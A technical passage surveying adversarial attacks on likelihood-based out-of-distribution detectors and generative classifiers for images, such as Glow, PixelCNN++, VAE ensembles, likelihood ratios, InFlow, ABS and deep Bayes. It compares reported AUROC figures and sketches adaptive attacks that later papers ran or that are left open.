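The first attacks on VAEs had a different aim. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter an image so that the VAE would reconstruct a different one. They chose a target image $x_t$ and looked for a small change $\delta$ that gave the altered image nearly the same distribution over codes:

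$$\min_\delta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z\mid x_t)\big)+C\|\delta\|$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty on large changes. VAEs were much harder to mislead than classifiers. Changes large enough to fool a classifier barely affected the reconstruction, and each step closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success with a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real images. On SVHN, they altered 100 images of other digits to make the model reconstruct each as a zero. Matching the target's code produced about 85 convincing zeros. Matching the target's reconstruction through the VAE's loss produced only about five, although both methods had worked well on MNIST.

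These attacks are more useful for causing false alarms than for getting an outlier accepted. If the input still looks like a seven but the reconstruction is a zero, the reconstruction term of the ELBO gets worse and the detector is more likely to reject the input. To get an outlier accepted, an attacker has to raise the ELBO itself, and a later attack that did so reduced a VAE detector's AUROC to 0.

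### Searching among recognisable outliers

Limiting pixel changes to a few levels keeps an outlier recognisable, but many larger changes do too. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for such changes using only the detector's scores. For each outlier, they looked for the rotation, shift, zoom and shear that made it look most normal to the detector. In a separate test, they adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They also trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on the outlier data and searched its 64-dimensional code space for new house numbers and faces that the detector would score as normal.

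The search makes a small random adjustment at each step. It keeps the adjustment if the novelty score falls and sometimes even if the score rises, so that it doesn't get stuck. After 2,000 steps, Yoon and colleagues took the image with the lowest novelty score. For comparison, they ran an attack that changed individual pixel values by up to about 2.5 levels, also without gradients. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

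| Outliers | Model | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, zoom and shear | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 7.6% | 7.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | Glow | 54.2% | 54.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| CelebA | PixelCNN++ | 63.9% | 64.4% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The house numbers already looked largely normal without an attack, so the faces are the better test. Searching over just four colour settings made nearly every face look more normal than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph. Unlike most of the earlier blurring and greying tests, this search started from outliers, and the altered faces should remain recognisable.

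The alterations probably work mostly by making the images simpler. The lowest brightness and contrast settings each halve the differences between pixels. Together they would save roughly 2 bits per value, or about 6,000 bits per image. Shifting or rotating an image can also leave plain areas at its edges. Yoon and colleagues found that the outliers these models most readily accepted were very blurry, with large areas of a single shade.

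The small pixel changes had no effect, but this reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the models. The attack had to search 3,072 separate values without gradients, whereas the colour search adjusted only four. Yoon and colleagues note that their version should be weaker than one with access to gradients.

In the worst case, Glow rated a generated face as more normal than all but about 24 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Some of the generator's outputs were noise instead of realistic pictures, but Yoon and colleagues kept them in the test because they were still outliers.

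A density model that avoids the failure on natural outliers can still fail under this search. Yoon and colleagues also tested a normalized autoencoder, which turns reconstruction error into a probability density and is trained to keep that density low away from the data. Its AUROC was 93.5% on unaltered house numbers but 0.5% on generated ones.

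## Do corrected likelihood scores hold up?

Most of the attacks described so far raised the likelihood a model assigns to an input. A high likelihood no longer guarantees acceptance if the detector corrects it first, as the input-complexity score does by subtracting file size. An attacker who knows about the correction would target the corrected score instead. The papers that introduced these corrections mainly report tests on natural outliers, and the few attacks they include did not target the corrected scores.

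### Subtracting the disagreement among models

Choi and colleagues trained several models and penalised inputs on which they disagreed. Models that start from different random weights should agree near the training data but may differ elsewhere, where training does little to constrain them. If $\ell_k(x)$ is the log-likelihood under model $k$, the score is the mean over the models minus the variance:

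$$W(x)=\frac1K\sum_k \ell_k(x)-\frac1K\sum_k\big(\ell_k(x)-\bar\ell(x)\big)^2$$

A low $W$ marks an outlier. The paper's title refers to this score as WAIC, after a statistical criterion of the same form. Choi and colleagues used five models at a time, Glows for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for the greyscale data, and got these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Outliers | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5% | 100% |
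| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet photographs | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mirrored CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 42.3% | 76.6% |

Mirrored photographs hardly count as outliers, since a truck facing left is as ordinary as one facing right. The upside-down photographs are a real failure for the detector, because a person would notice them at once. On credit card transactions, the ensemble detected fraud with an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 94.6% for a single model.

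The SVHN result puzzled Choi and colleagues. When they fitted an ensemble to samples from a Gaussian, $W$ was highest at the centre. It should therefore not reject house numbers, whose codes lie too close to the centre. They observed that the lengths of these codes varied more from model to model than those of CIFAR-10 images.

The formula's ranking also depends on the unit of measurement, because the variance is in squared units. The gap of 3,302 bits between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow is about 2,289 nats. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN, or only 0.02 bits per dimension, would be enough to reverse the ranking. If the whole score were computed in bits per dimension, the models would have to disagree about 46 times as much to reverse it. Small differences in training or implementation could therefore change the result.

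### Who was the attack aimed at?

Choi and colleagues also made nonsense images that a VAE would rate as very likely. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the kind that PGD repeats. On these images, the likelihood estimate from a single VAE had an AUROC of 0% when the VAE was trained on MNIST and 0.1% when it was trained on FashionMNIST. The ensemble score and the VAE's code term alone each had an AUROC of 100% in both cases.

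This result is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack targeted the likelihood bound and not the scores that detected it. The reconstruction term makes up most of the bound, so the gradient mainly improved the reconstruction. The attack had no constraint to keep the codes near the prior, and the code term detected their shift away from it. The attack also didn't optimize for agreement among the five models.

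An attacker who knew about the ensemble could follow the gradient of $W$ itself:

$$\nabla W=\frac1K\sum_k\big[1-2(\ell_k-\bar\ell)\big]\nabla\ell_k$$

The bracket is large for models that assign the image a below-average likelihood and negative for those that assign it one well above average, so each step brings the models' likelihoods closer together. This takes about five times as much computation as attacking one model. The attacker could evade the code term by adding it to the objective. Choi and colleagues tried neither approach, and they attacked only the VAEs, not the Glow models used for the SVHN result.

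### Can others reproduce the SVHN result?

Three later teams got much worse results with the ensemble score. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 and found that images of house numbers had scores that overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images. They noticed that Choi and colleagues had used a different optimiser and stopped training early, but changing either did not affect the results.

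Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used an ensemble of five PixelCNN++ models and got an AUROC of 14.6% on SVHN, compared with 9.5% for plain likelihood. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the ensemble reached 22.1%. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, returned to Glow. They did not test SVHN, but their ensemble detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 50.4%, compared with the 99.7% Choi and colleagues had reported. Choi and colleagues' figures may be correct for their five models, but they do not reliably predict how another ensemble will perform.

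### Testing whether the likelihood is typical

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed takes a batch of $M$ inputs and rejects the whole batch if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat{\mathbb H}\right|>\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb H}$ is the model's estimated entropy. Averaging over the training images gave better detection than averaging over the model's own samples. To set $\varepsilon$, they drew 50 random batches of size $M$ from held-out normal images and chose a limit that 99% of them stayed within. The test rejected the following shares of outlier batches:

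| Model and training data | Outliers | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation but not the gap between the sources. Suppose the scores of CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension. A band that contains 99% of single images extends about 1.55 bits either side of the mean, and the average house-number image, 1.07 bits from the mean, falls inside it. For pairs, the band shrinks to 1.09 bits, so about half of the pairs of house-number images fall outside. For batches of ten, it shrinks to 0.49 bits, and nearly all batches of house-number images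 fall outside.

Larger batches don't help the test if outliers have the same average likelihood as the training data. Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces. The CIFAR-10 average was closer to the training average than the unseen faces' average was, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR-10 images would also have rejected the faces. With a CIFAR-10 model, the test rejected only about 20% of outlier batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per batch.

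An attacker can also hide an unusual image in a batch of ordinary ones. One house number among nine ordinary photographs moves the average by about 0.11 bits per dimension, well inside the band of 0.49. A detector that has to judge a single image cannot use a batch.

To pass the typicality test, an attacker aims for an average likelihood instead of a high one. An attacker with gradients can do this by minimising $\big(-\log p(x)-\hat{\mathbb H}\big)^2$. If the outlier's likelihood starts too low, the attacker raises it as before and stops at the right value. If it starts too high, a little noise will bring it down. In Kim and Yoon's test, barely visible noise moved the average likelihood of house numbers from above that of CIFAR-10 photographs to below it, so some smaller amount of noise must make the two averages match.

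Nalisnick and colleagues proved that their test detects outliers in large enough batches unless the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's. A deliberate attack would create that exception. Comparing the whole distribution of likelihoods instead of the average would not stop the attack, since the attacker could give each image a different target likelihood within the normal range. Nalisnick and colleagues did not run such an attack.

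A variant for flows checks whether the code has the typical length, $\sqrt d$. Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 74.4% on SVHN with it, but only 22.9% on CelebA. Osada and colleagues found one reason it can fail. For images altered to fool a classifier, two separate parts of the code deviated from normal, but the deviations offset each other in the total length.

### Dividing by a background model

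Ren and colleagues start from the idea that an image consists of a background, which many sources share, and content specific to the training data. They train a second model of the same type on corrupted images, in which random values replace a fraction of the pixels. The corruption destroys the objects but leaves much of the background predictable. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio between the two models,

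$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. A low ratio marks an outlier.

Consider an image of a digit with 600 black background pixels and 184 stroke pixels, and an image of a shirt with 300 background pixels and 484 fabric pixels. Suppose each background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode under both the main model and the background model. The main model was not trained on digits, so each stroke pixel takes 6 bits under either model. Each fabric pixel takes 4.5 bits under the main model and 5.5 under the background model. Under the main model, the digit then takes 1,164 bits in total and the shirt 2,208, so plain likelihood ranks the digit higher. The log-likelihood ratio between the two models is 0 bits for the digit and 484 bits for the shirt, so it correctly ranks the shirt higher.

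Real models behave much like this. The share of black pixels in an image correlated at 0.85 with its likelihood under a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, and *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) likewise attributes the high likelihood of digits to their black backgrounds. The ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% on MNIST and, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, from 9.5% to about 93% on SVHN. On short DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, where the share of the bases G and C distorts the likelihood, it raised the AUROC only from 62.6% to 75.5%.

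The amount of corruption matters a great deal. Ren and colleagues chose it, along with a penalty on large weights, by testing on other outliers, such as the letters in NotMNIST, where the AUROC ranged from 35.8% to 79.8% depending on the settings. When they chose the settings using artificially corrupted images of clothing instead of real outliers, the AUROC on MNIST was still 95.8%.

Later tests were less encouraging. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, got an AUROC of 22.4% on SVHN and 66.8% on CelebA for models trained on CIFAR-10. They corrupted 20% of the pixels, whereas Ren and colleagues had found 10% best for this data, which may explain part of the difference. Osada and colleagues, using Glow, got 59.8% on CelebA and 0.8% on random noise. The noise result is odd, because a model trained on corrupted images should assign noise a higher likelihood than the main model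 does, which would lower the ratio and make rejection more likely.

The ratio should at least resist greying and blurring, because both models predict plain areas well, so those areas add little to it. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, it detected single-colour images with an AUROC of 91.8%. But the score is still a sum over pixels, so in the example above, an attacker who placed a digit beside half a shirt would gain about 242 bits without any knowledge of the models. An attacker with access to both models could run PGD on the ratio, whose gradient is just the difference between the two models' gradients. Ren and colleagues did not test either attack.

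### Measuring how badly the encoder did

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) report in *Likelihood Regret* that these corrections work less well for VAEs, whose likelihoods differ less from one data set to another. Their VAE, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 3.63 on SVHN, a gap of 0.49, compared with 1.18 for PixelCNN. They suggest that the VAE's narrow code forces it to ignore some of the information in an image.

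Their alternative uses the fact that the encoder learned to serve the training data as a whole. For each new image, they keep the decoder fixed and search for the mean and variance of the code that maximise the ELBO for that image alone. Likelihood regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_\tau \mathcal L(x;\theta,\tau)-\mathcal L(x;\theta,\tau_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ELBO, $\theta$ is the decoder's weights, $\tau_{\text{enc}}$ is the code distribution the encoder outputs, and $\tau$ is any alternative. For a familiar image, the encoder's distribution should already be close to the best one, so a large regret marks an outlier.

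Both terms contain the same log-likelihood, which cancels and leaves only the encoder's errors:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{enc}}\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)-\min_\tau\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\tau\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

Regret therefore measures how much worse the encoder did on an image than it could have done, not how improbable the image is. This explains why the score can avoid the usual bias towards simple images, but it also means a very improbable image passes if the encoder handles it well.

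On samples of 1,000 images from each source, regret raised the AUROC from 16.5% to 99.9% for clothing against digits, and from 16.1% to 87.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Regret requires a separate optimisation for every input. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Kumar and colleagues later got 76.3% on SVHN, 78.6% on CelebA and 73.9% on random noise, so regret held up better when retested than the ensemble or the ratio.

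Xiao and colleagues did not attack the detector. An attacker would not have to differentiate through the inner search. At a maximum, small changes in $\tau$ have no first-order effect on the ELBO, so the attacker can find the best code, hold it fixed and take the gradient of the two ELBO terms with respect to the image. Each step requires one more search, much as normal use of the detector does.

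A hierarchical VAE stacks several layers of codes, from fine detail at the bottom to overall structure at the top. Adding layers does not solve the problem by itself. Xiao and colleagues report that very deep hierarchies had only slightly reduced the tendency to rate outliers as likely, and had made the likelihood estimates much worse. Havtorn and colleagues proposed in 2021 to compare two bounds from the same hierarchical model:

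$$\mathcal L(x)-\mathcal L^{>k}(x)$$

The first bound uses codes that the encoder infers from the image at every layer. The second uses the encoder only above layer $k$ and draws the lower codes from the model's prior. If the model captures the overall structure of an image, the detail it generates is plausible and the second bound is only slightly lower than the first. The second bound is much lower if the model captures only edges and textures, and this large difference marks an outlier. Both bounds are differentiable, so a PGD attack could minimise the difference directly. Smoothing away the detail that the lower codes carry might also work, though that is a guess.

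### Claims of robustness

InFlow is a flow with a switch. For each input, a function $c(x)$ equals 1 if the input seems normal and 0 if not, and it multiplies the scales and shifts in every coupling layer:

$$y_{\text{change}}=x_{\text{change}}\odot e^{\,c(x)\,s(x_{\text{id}})}+c(x)\,t(x_{\text{id}})$$

If the switch marks an input as abnormal ($c(x)=0$), the layers leave its pixel values unchanged. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold at the highest log-density an unchanged input could have, so the detector rejects essentially all such inputs, and the flow's own likelihood has little effect on the decision.

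The switch depends on a statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy. An encoder reduces each image to 32 numbers, and the test compares 50 new images with 250 normal ones. It then shuffles the two groups 100 times to see whether the difference between them could be due to chance. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% on SVHN and CelebA and 55.6% on TinyImageNet. These figures are hard to compare with those of detectors that score one image at a time. The test also separated slightly brightened photographs from normal ones perfectly, but did worse than chance on photographs with slight Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 22.9%.

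To test InFlow's robustness, Kumar and colleagues altered screenshots from three Atari games to make game-playing agents choose bad moves. The limit on each pixel's change ranged from 0.0008 to 0.005. InFlow's AUROC on the altered images was 97–100% for Breakout, 88–98% for Enduro, and 60–65% for RoadRunner. They suggest that the changes are harder to detect in RoadRunner's detailed images, and that the game's wider choice of moves makes the agent easier to mislead.

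The attack was not adaptive, because it targeted the agents and ignored InFlow. PGD on InFlow's final score would fail, but only because $c(x)$ has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The quantity that determines $c(x)$ is smooth, so an attacker could adjust the images' thousands of pixel values until their 32 numbers resembled those of normal images. The attacker could also slip one bad image into a batch of 49 good ones.

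Osada and colleagues proposed a different score for flows. A flow is invertible in theory, but rounding errors mean that a computer does not recover the input exactly, and they argue that these errors grow off the manifold of normal data. To magnify the effect, they shift the code $z=f(x)$ before inverting it:

$$R(x)=\left\|x-f^{-1}\!\left(z+\lambda\,\xi(z)\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right)\right\|,\qquad |\xi(z)|=\left(\frac{\|z\|-\sqrt d}{\sqrt d}\right)^2$$

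The shift grows as the length of the code departs from $\sqrt d$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. They compared this score with several earlier corrections on the same CIFAR-10 Glow. Besides faces, they used images altered by PGD, or by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that fools a classifier. The AUROCs were:

| Score | CelebA | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | Carlini–Wagner |
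|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 50.4% | 41.8% | 73.2% | 47.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 59.8% | 59.1% | 76.1% | 52.3% |
| Input complexity | 72.0% | 60.7% | 98.8% | 51.3% |
| Code length | 84.9% | 75.2% | 99.0% | 51.1% |
| Penalised reconstruction | 93.6% | 92.2% | 99.9% | 95.0% |

All of these attacks targeted a classifier, not the detector. The first four scores still barely beat chance, or fell below it, on the Carlini–Wagner images, all of which the classifier got wrong. An attacker can get past these corrections without knowing about them, as long as the change to the image is small enough.

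The new score did much better, but Osada and colleagues acknowledge that it would struggle to detect images that lie on the manifold and have typical codes, which an adaptive attack might produce. Bringing the code's length to $\sqrt d$ would be enough to remove the shift, leaving only the rounding errors. These errors provide no useful gradient, but the attacks on PixelDefend overcame a similar obstacle.

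## Did the first generative classifiers resist attack?

The detectors described so far check whether an image is normal without considering its class. When one of them screens images for a separate classifier, the attacker needs an image that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels. The attacks on PixelDefend found such images easily. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) argues that this was bound to happen, because many altered images look like normal data and the classifier behind the generative model is as vulnerable as before.

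The first generative classifiers replaced the separate classifier with one density model for each class. As with the cat and the dog earlier, a 4 altered to pass as a 9 then needs a high density under the model of nines, or its low density will reveal the attack.

### One model for each digit

Schott and colleagues call their method analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained ten VAEs on MNIST, one per digit, with codes of only eight numbers. Small changes to an image can mislead a VAE's encoder, so they used the encoders only during training. To score a new image, they search for the code that explains it best. For each digit, they try 8,000 random codes and improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. If $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder for digit $c$ produces from code $z$, the score is, apart from a constant,

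$$\ell^*_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-G_c(z)\|^2-K(z)\right]$$

Here $K(z)$ is the usual penalty for codes far from the prior, and $\sigma$ sets how much pixel errors count. The reconstruction term dominates, so the classifier usually picks the digit whose decoder can reproduce the image most accurately.

Bayes' rule alone would still give high confidence to an image that fits one digit badly and the other nine even worse. To prevent this, Schott and colleagues added a constant $\eta$ to every term:

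$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell^*_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell^*_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is a fitted scale. When an image fits no digit, $\eta$ outweighs all the exponentials and every digit gets a probability of about 10%. The value of $\eta$ was chosen so that the median confidence on clean test images was 90%. If the other nine exponentials are negligible, the confidence is 90% when the largest one is 80 times $\eta$ and 18% when it equals $\eta$. Without $\eta$, the confidence would be nearly 100% in both cases. A threshold on this confidence would turn ABS into a novelty detector.

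### How far must an attacker move a digit?

The score depends on squared distances, which lets Schott and colleagues calculate how large a change must be before the label can switch. Let $r$ be the distance from an image to its reconstruction by the correct digit's decoder, and let $d_c$ be the distance to the closest image that the decoder for another digit $c$ can produce. A change of length $\varepsilon$ can raise $r$ to at most $r+\varepsilon$ and lower $d_c$ to at least $d_c-\varepsilon$. Ignoring the code penalties, the correct digit therefore keeps winning as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half of $d_c-r$. If $r$ is 4 and the smallest $d_c$ is 6, no change shorter than 1 can alter the label. With the penalties included, their inequalities give

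$$\varepsilon_x=\min_{c\ne y}\;\max\left\{0,\;\frac{d_c^2-r^2-2\sigma^2(K_y-K_0)}{2(d_c+r)}\right\}$$

where $K_y$ is the penalty on the correct digit's code and $K_0$ is the smallest possible penalty.

The average bound on MNIST test images was 0.69, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. A change of length 0.69, spread evenly over the image, would alter each pixel by about 6 levels out of 255. The new bound holds only if the search finds the true minimum for $d_c$, since missing a closer image would make the bound too large. Schott and colleagues think a thorough search of eight dimensions generally comes very close to that minimum. The bound covers only changes to an image's label, so it doesn't limit how much confidence an outlier can get.

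They also ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change to each image. They could not compute exact gradients through the search, so their gradient attacks on ABS used numerical estimates. One new attack, designed for ABS, repeatedly moved the image 1% of the way towards its best reconstruction as a wrong digit. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, then the accuracy when changes stay within the limit. Binary ABS first rounds each pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues.

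| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of 1.5 | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% |
| 0.3 for any pixel | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.23 / 8% | 0.44 / 77% |
| 12 pixels changed | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% | 22 / 78% | 36 / 82% |

ABS did very well against changes of limited Euclidean length and changes to a few pixels, but it failed when the attacker could alter every pixel by up to 0.3. Binary ABS resisted that attack, probably in large part because it rounds its inputs. An ordinary network reached 64% accuracy under the same limit when it rounded its inputs, up from 0% without rounding.

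The smallest changes that fooled ABS often produced images that looked halfway between two digits, as one would hope from a model that has learned their shapes. But the median length of these changes was more than three times the average length guaranteed to be safe, so stronger attacks could exist. The attack designed for ABS was also less effective than a general-purpose one that used estimated gradients.

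In another test, closer to an out-of-distribution attack, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned one digit a probability of at least 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached this level on images that nobody could recognise as digits. ABS did not give confident answers to such images. Adding the constant $\eta$ to ordinary networks did not help, so the density models must have been essential. However, the test started only from noise, and a handwritten letter O would probably pass as a zero without any attack.

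### Deep Bayes and its three rejection rules

The deep Bayes classifiers that Li and colleagues developed at about the same time replace the slow search with an encoder and ten random codes per class. They compared several ways of arranging the image $x$, label $y$ and code $z$. The most robust, which they call GBZ, generates both the image and the label from the code:

$$p(x,y,z)=p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$$

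Two of their three rejection rules are the density tests described earlier. The marginal rule uses $p(x)$, and the logit rule uses the joint density of the image and its predicted label. The third, the divergence rule, compares an image's class probabilities with their average over training images of the predicted class. It rejects the image if the distance between them, usually KL divergence, is too large.

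The divergence rule catches ambiguous images but doesn't use the input's density, so it also works with ordinary classifiers. None of the rules rejects an image for being too probable. Li and colleagues knew about the SVHN failure and suggested a second threshold to deal with it, but left that for later work.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy to 31%, and a variant of PGD with momentum reduced it to 5%. The accuracy of three other generative designs fell below 10%. The classifiers therefore offered little security on their own, and the defence depended on rejecting altered inputs. At this size of change, the marginal and logit rules detected the altered digits, which were visibly distorted.

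For photographs, Li and colleagues used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because two of their generative classifiers got less than 50% of clean images right on the full ten classes. The generative classifiers got about 90% right on the two-class set. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 levels out of 255, GBZ kept 66% accuracy under PGD and 38% under the momentum variant. But the marginal and logit rules failed to detect the successful attacks, even though the changes were visible. To handle all ten classes, they later modelled the features of a pretrained classifier, VGG16, instead of pixels. The resulting classifiers got about 90% of clean images right and were more robust than VGG16 alone.

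The attacker in all of these tests did not know that there was a detector. In a supplementary test, Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge and minimised

$$\log p(y\mid x')+\lambda\max\big(0,\,s(x')-\delta\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $x'$ is the altered image, $s$ is the detector's score and $\delta$ is its threshold. A larger $\lambda$ puts more effort into avoiding rejection. These are the results for GBZ and the logit rule on digits, with changes of up to 0.2. The last column follows from the other two.

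| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images that fooled both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the attack could not break the classifier and the detector together. That is a fair summary of their results for digits, where the attack fooled both on at most 22% of images, but not for airplanes and frogs. With changes of up to 0.1, GBZ's accuracy was about 60% and the logit rule detected only about 6% of attacks, so over a third of the images got past both. For GBY, a related design in which the code depends on the label, the figures were about 30% and 1%, so nearly 70% got past both. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" near the training data where the model's density was wrongly high.

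They also tested whether the classifiers seemed robust only because their gradients were misleading. GBZ kept 79% accuracy on digits under an attack that estimated gradients from the outputs, but only 30% under PGD with exact gradients. They took PGD's greater success as evidence that the gradients were reliable.

### An attack on the whole defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, including deep Bayes. For deep Bayes, they used the original code and focused on GBZ with the divergence rule, which they considered the best-performing combination. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, where the classifier used VGG16 features.

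Running PGD for longer with more random codes did not help, but random changes with many restarts reduced the accuracy on MNIST to below 50% within a few thousand attempts. This happened because the model's scores were noisy, not because of the changes themselves. With only ten random codes per class, the scores varied so much that the model misclassified even clean images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same unaltered image until the model got it wrong. At an error rate of 5%, 14 submissions would give a better than even chance of at least one wrong answer. Using more codes would fix this but make every classification slower.

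To find changes that worked reliably, Tramèr and colleagues split each class's score into four parts: the reconstruction error, the error in the label decoded from the code, and two terms for the probability of the code. Only the label error differed much between classes, so the reconstruction had little influence on which digit won. This undermines the original argument for GBZ, which was that the reconstruction would make it hard for a false 9 to win. The decision came mainly from a network that predicts a label from the code, much as an ordinary classifier predicts one from an image.

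They therefore ran PGD on the label error alone, averaging over 100 random codes. The original model's accuracy on the resulting images was below 5% for both data sets. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs.

Their first attempt to fool the detector as well, by minimising its divergence directly, was slow and unsuccessful. A simpler approach worked on CIFAR-10. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and altered the input until its VGG16 features $\Phi$ matched, by minimising

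$$\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|^2$$

The classifier and the detector both use only these features, so they respond to the altered image as they would to the clean one. The attack fooled both every time. It should also defeat the marginal and logit rules on this model, because their densities depend on the same features.

On MNIST, PGD on the classification loss was enough to fool both the classifier and the detector, if it stopped as soon as the detector accepted a misclassified image. The model draws random codes, so each altered digit succeeded with 90% probability. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not affect clean accuracy, the success rate rose to 100%.

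They reported no attack on the marginal or logit rules for digits, so the best available figure for those rules is still the 22% from Li and colleagues' own test. A better attack might well exceed it.

### How the digit model has fared since

ABS lacks the two weaknesses that made GBZ easy to attack. It keeps the best of thousands of codes instead of averaging over ten random ones, so its results should depend less on chance. Its decisions also depend mainly on reconstruction error. Tramèr and colleagues left testing their attacks on ABS as an open exercise.

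Chen, Xie and Zhu attacked ABS by treating its search as a path through code space and tracing that path backwards to calculate how the result depends on the image. This gave them the gradient that Schott and colleagues had to estimate. They report that their attack breaks ABS more effectively than others, including the gradient-replacement method that had worked on PixelDefend. The 2018 accuracy figures for ABS are therefore probably too high.

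Even those figures no longer look exceptional. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) considers an attacker who can choose among three ways of limiting the change to an image. An adversarially trained network kept 58.4% accuracy on MNIST against this attacker. Judging by the results Schott and colleagues published, Binary ABS could reach at most 39% and ABS at most 8%.

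Some of the robustness may also be insensitivity to changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered digits until people saw a different one. They took the closest training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copied over as few of the differences as they could. Forty people labelled the results. For images whose label had changed, the classifiers agreed with people this often:

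| How the images were altered | Ordinary network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 18% | 8% |

The samples are small, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts with the 0.3 limit changed what people saw. Still, ABS did worse than the undefended network in every row. The successful few-pixel alterations changed a median of 25 pixels, whereas the attacks by Schott and colleagues needed a median of 36 to change Binary ABS's answer. Squared error may explain part of this, because it gives no extra weight to the few pixels that distinguish a 3 from a 5.

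Squared error could also explain how ABS handles ordinary image corruption. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, corrupted the MNIST test images in 15 ways that leave the digits readable. ABS averaged 82% accuracy and an ordinary network 91%. ABS did better with zigzags and dotted lines, but its accuracy was only 52% with fog and 24% when the colours in a vertical stripe were inverted. The ordinary network scored over 91% on both. Low accuracy would matter less if ABS's confidence on these images were also low, but Mu and Gilmer measured only accuracy.

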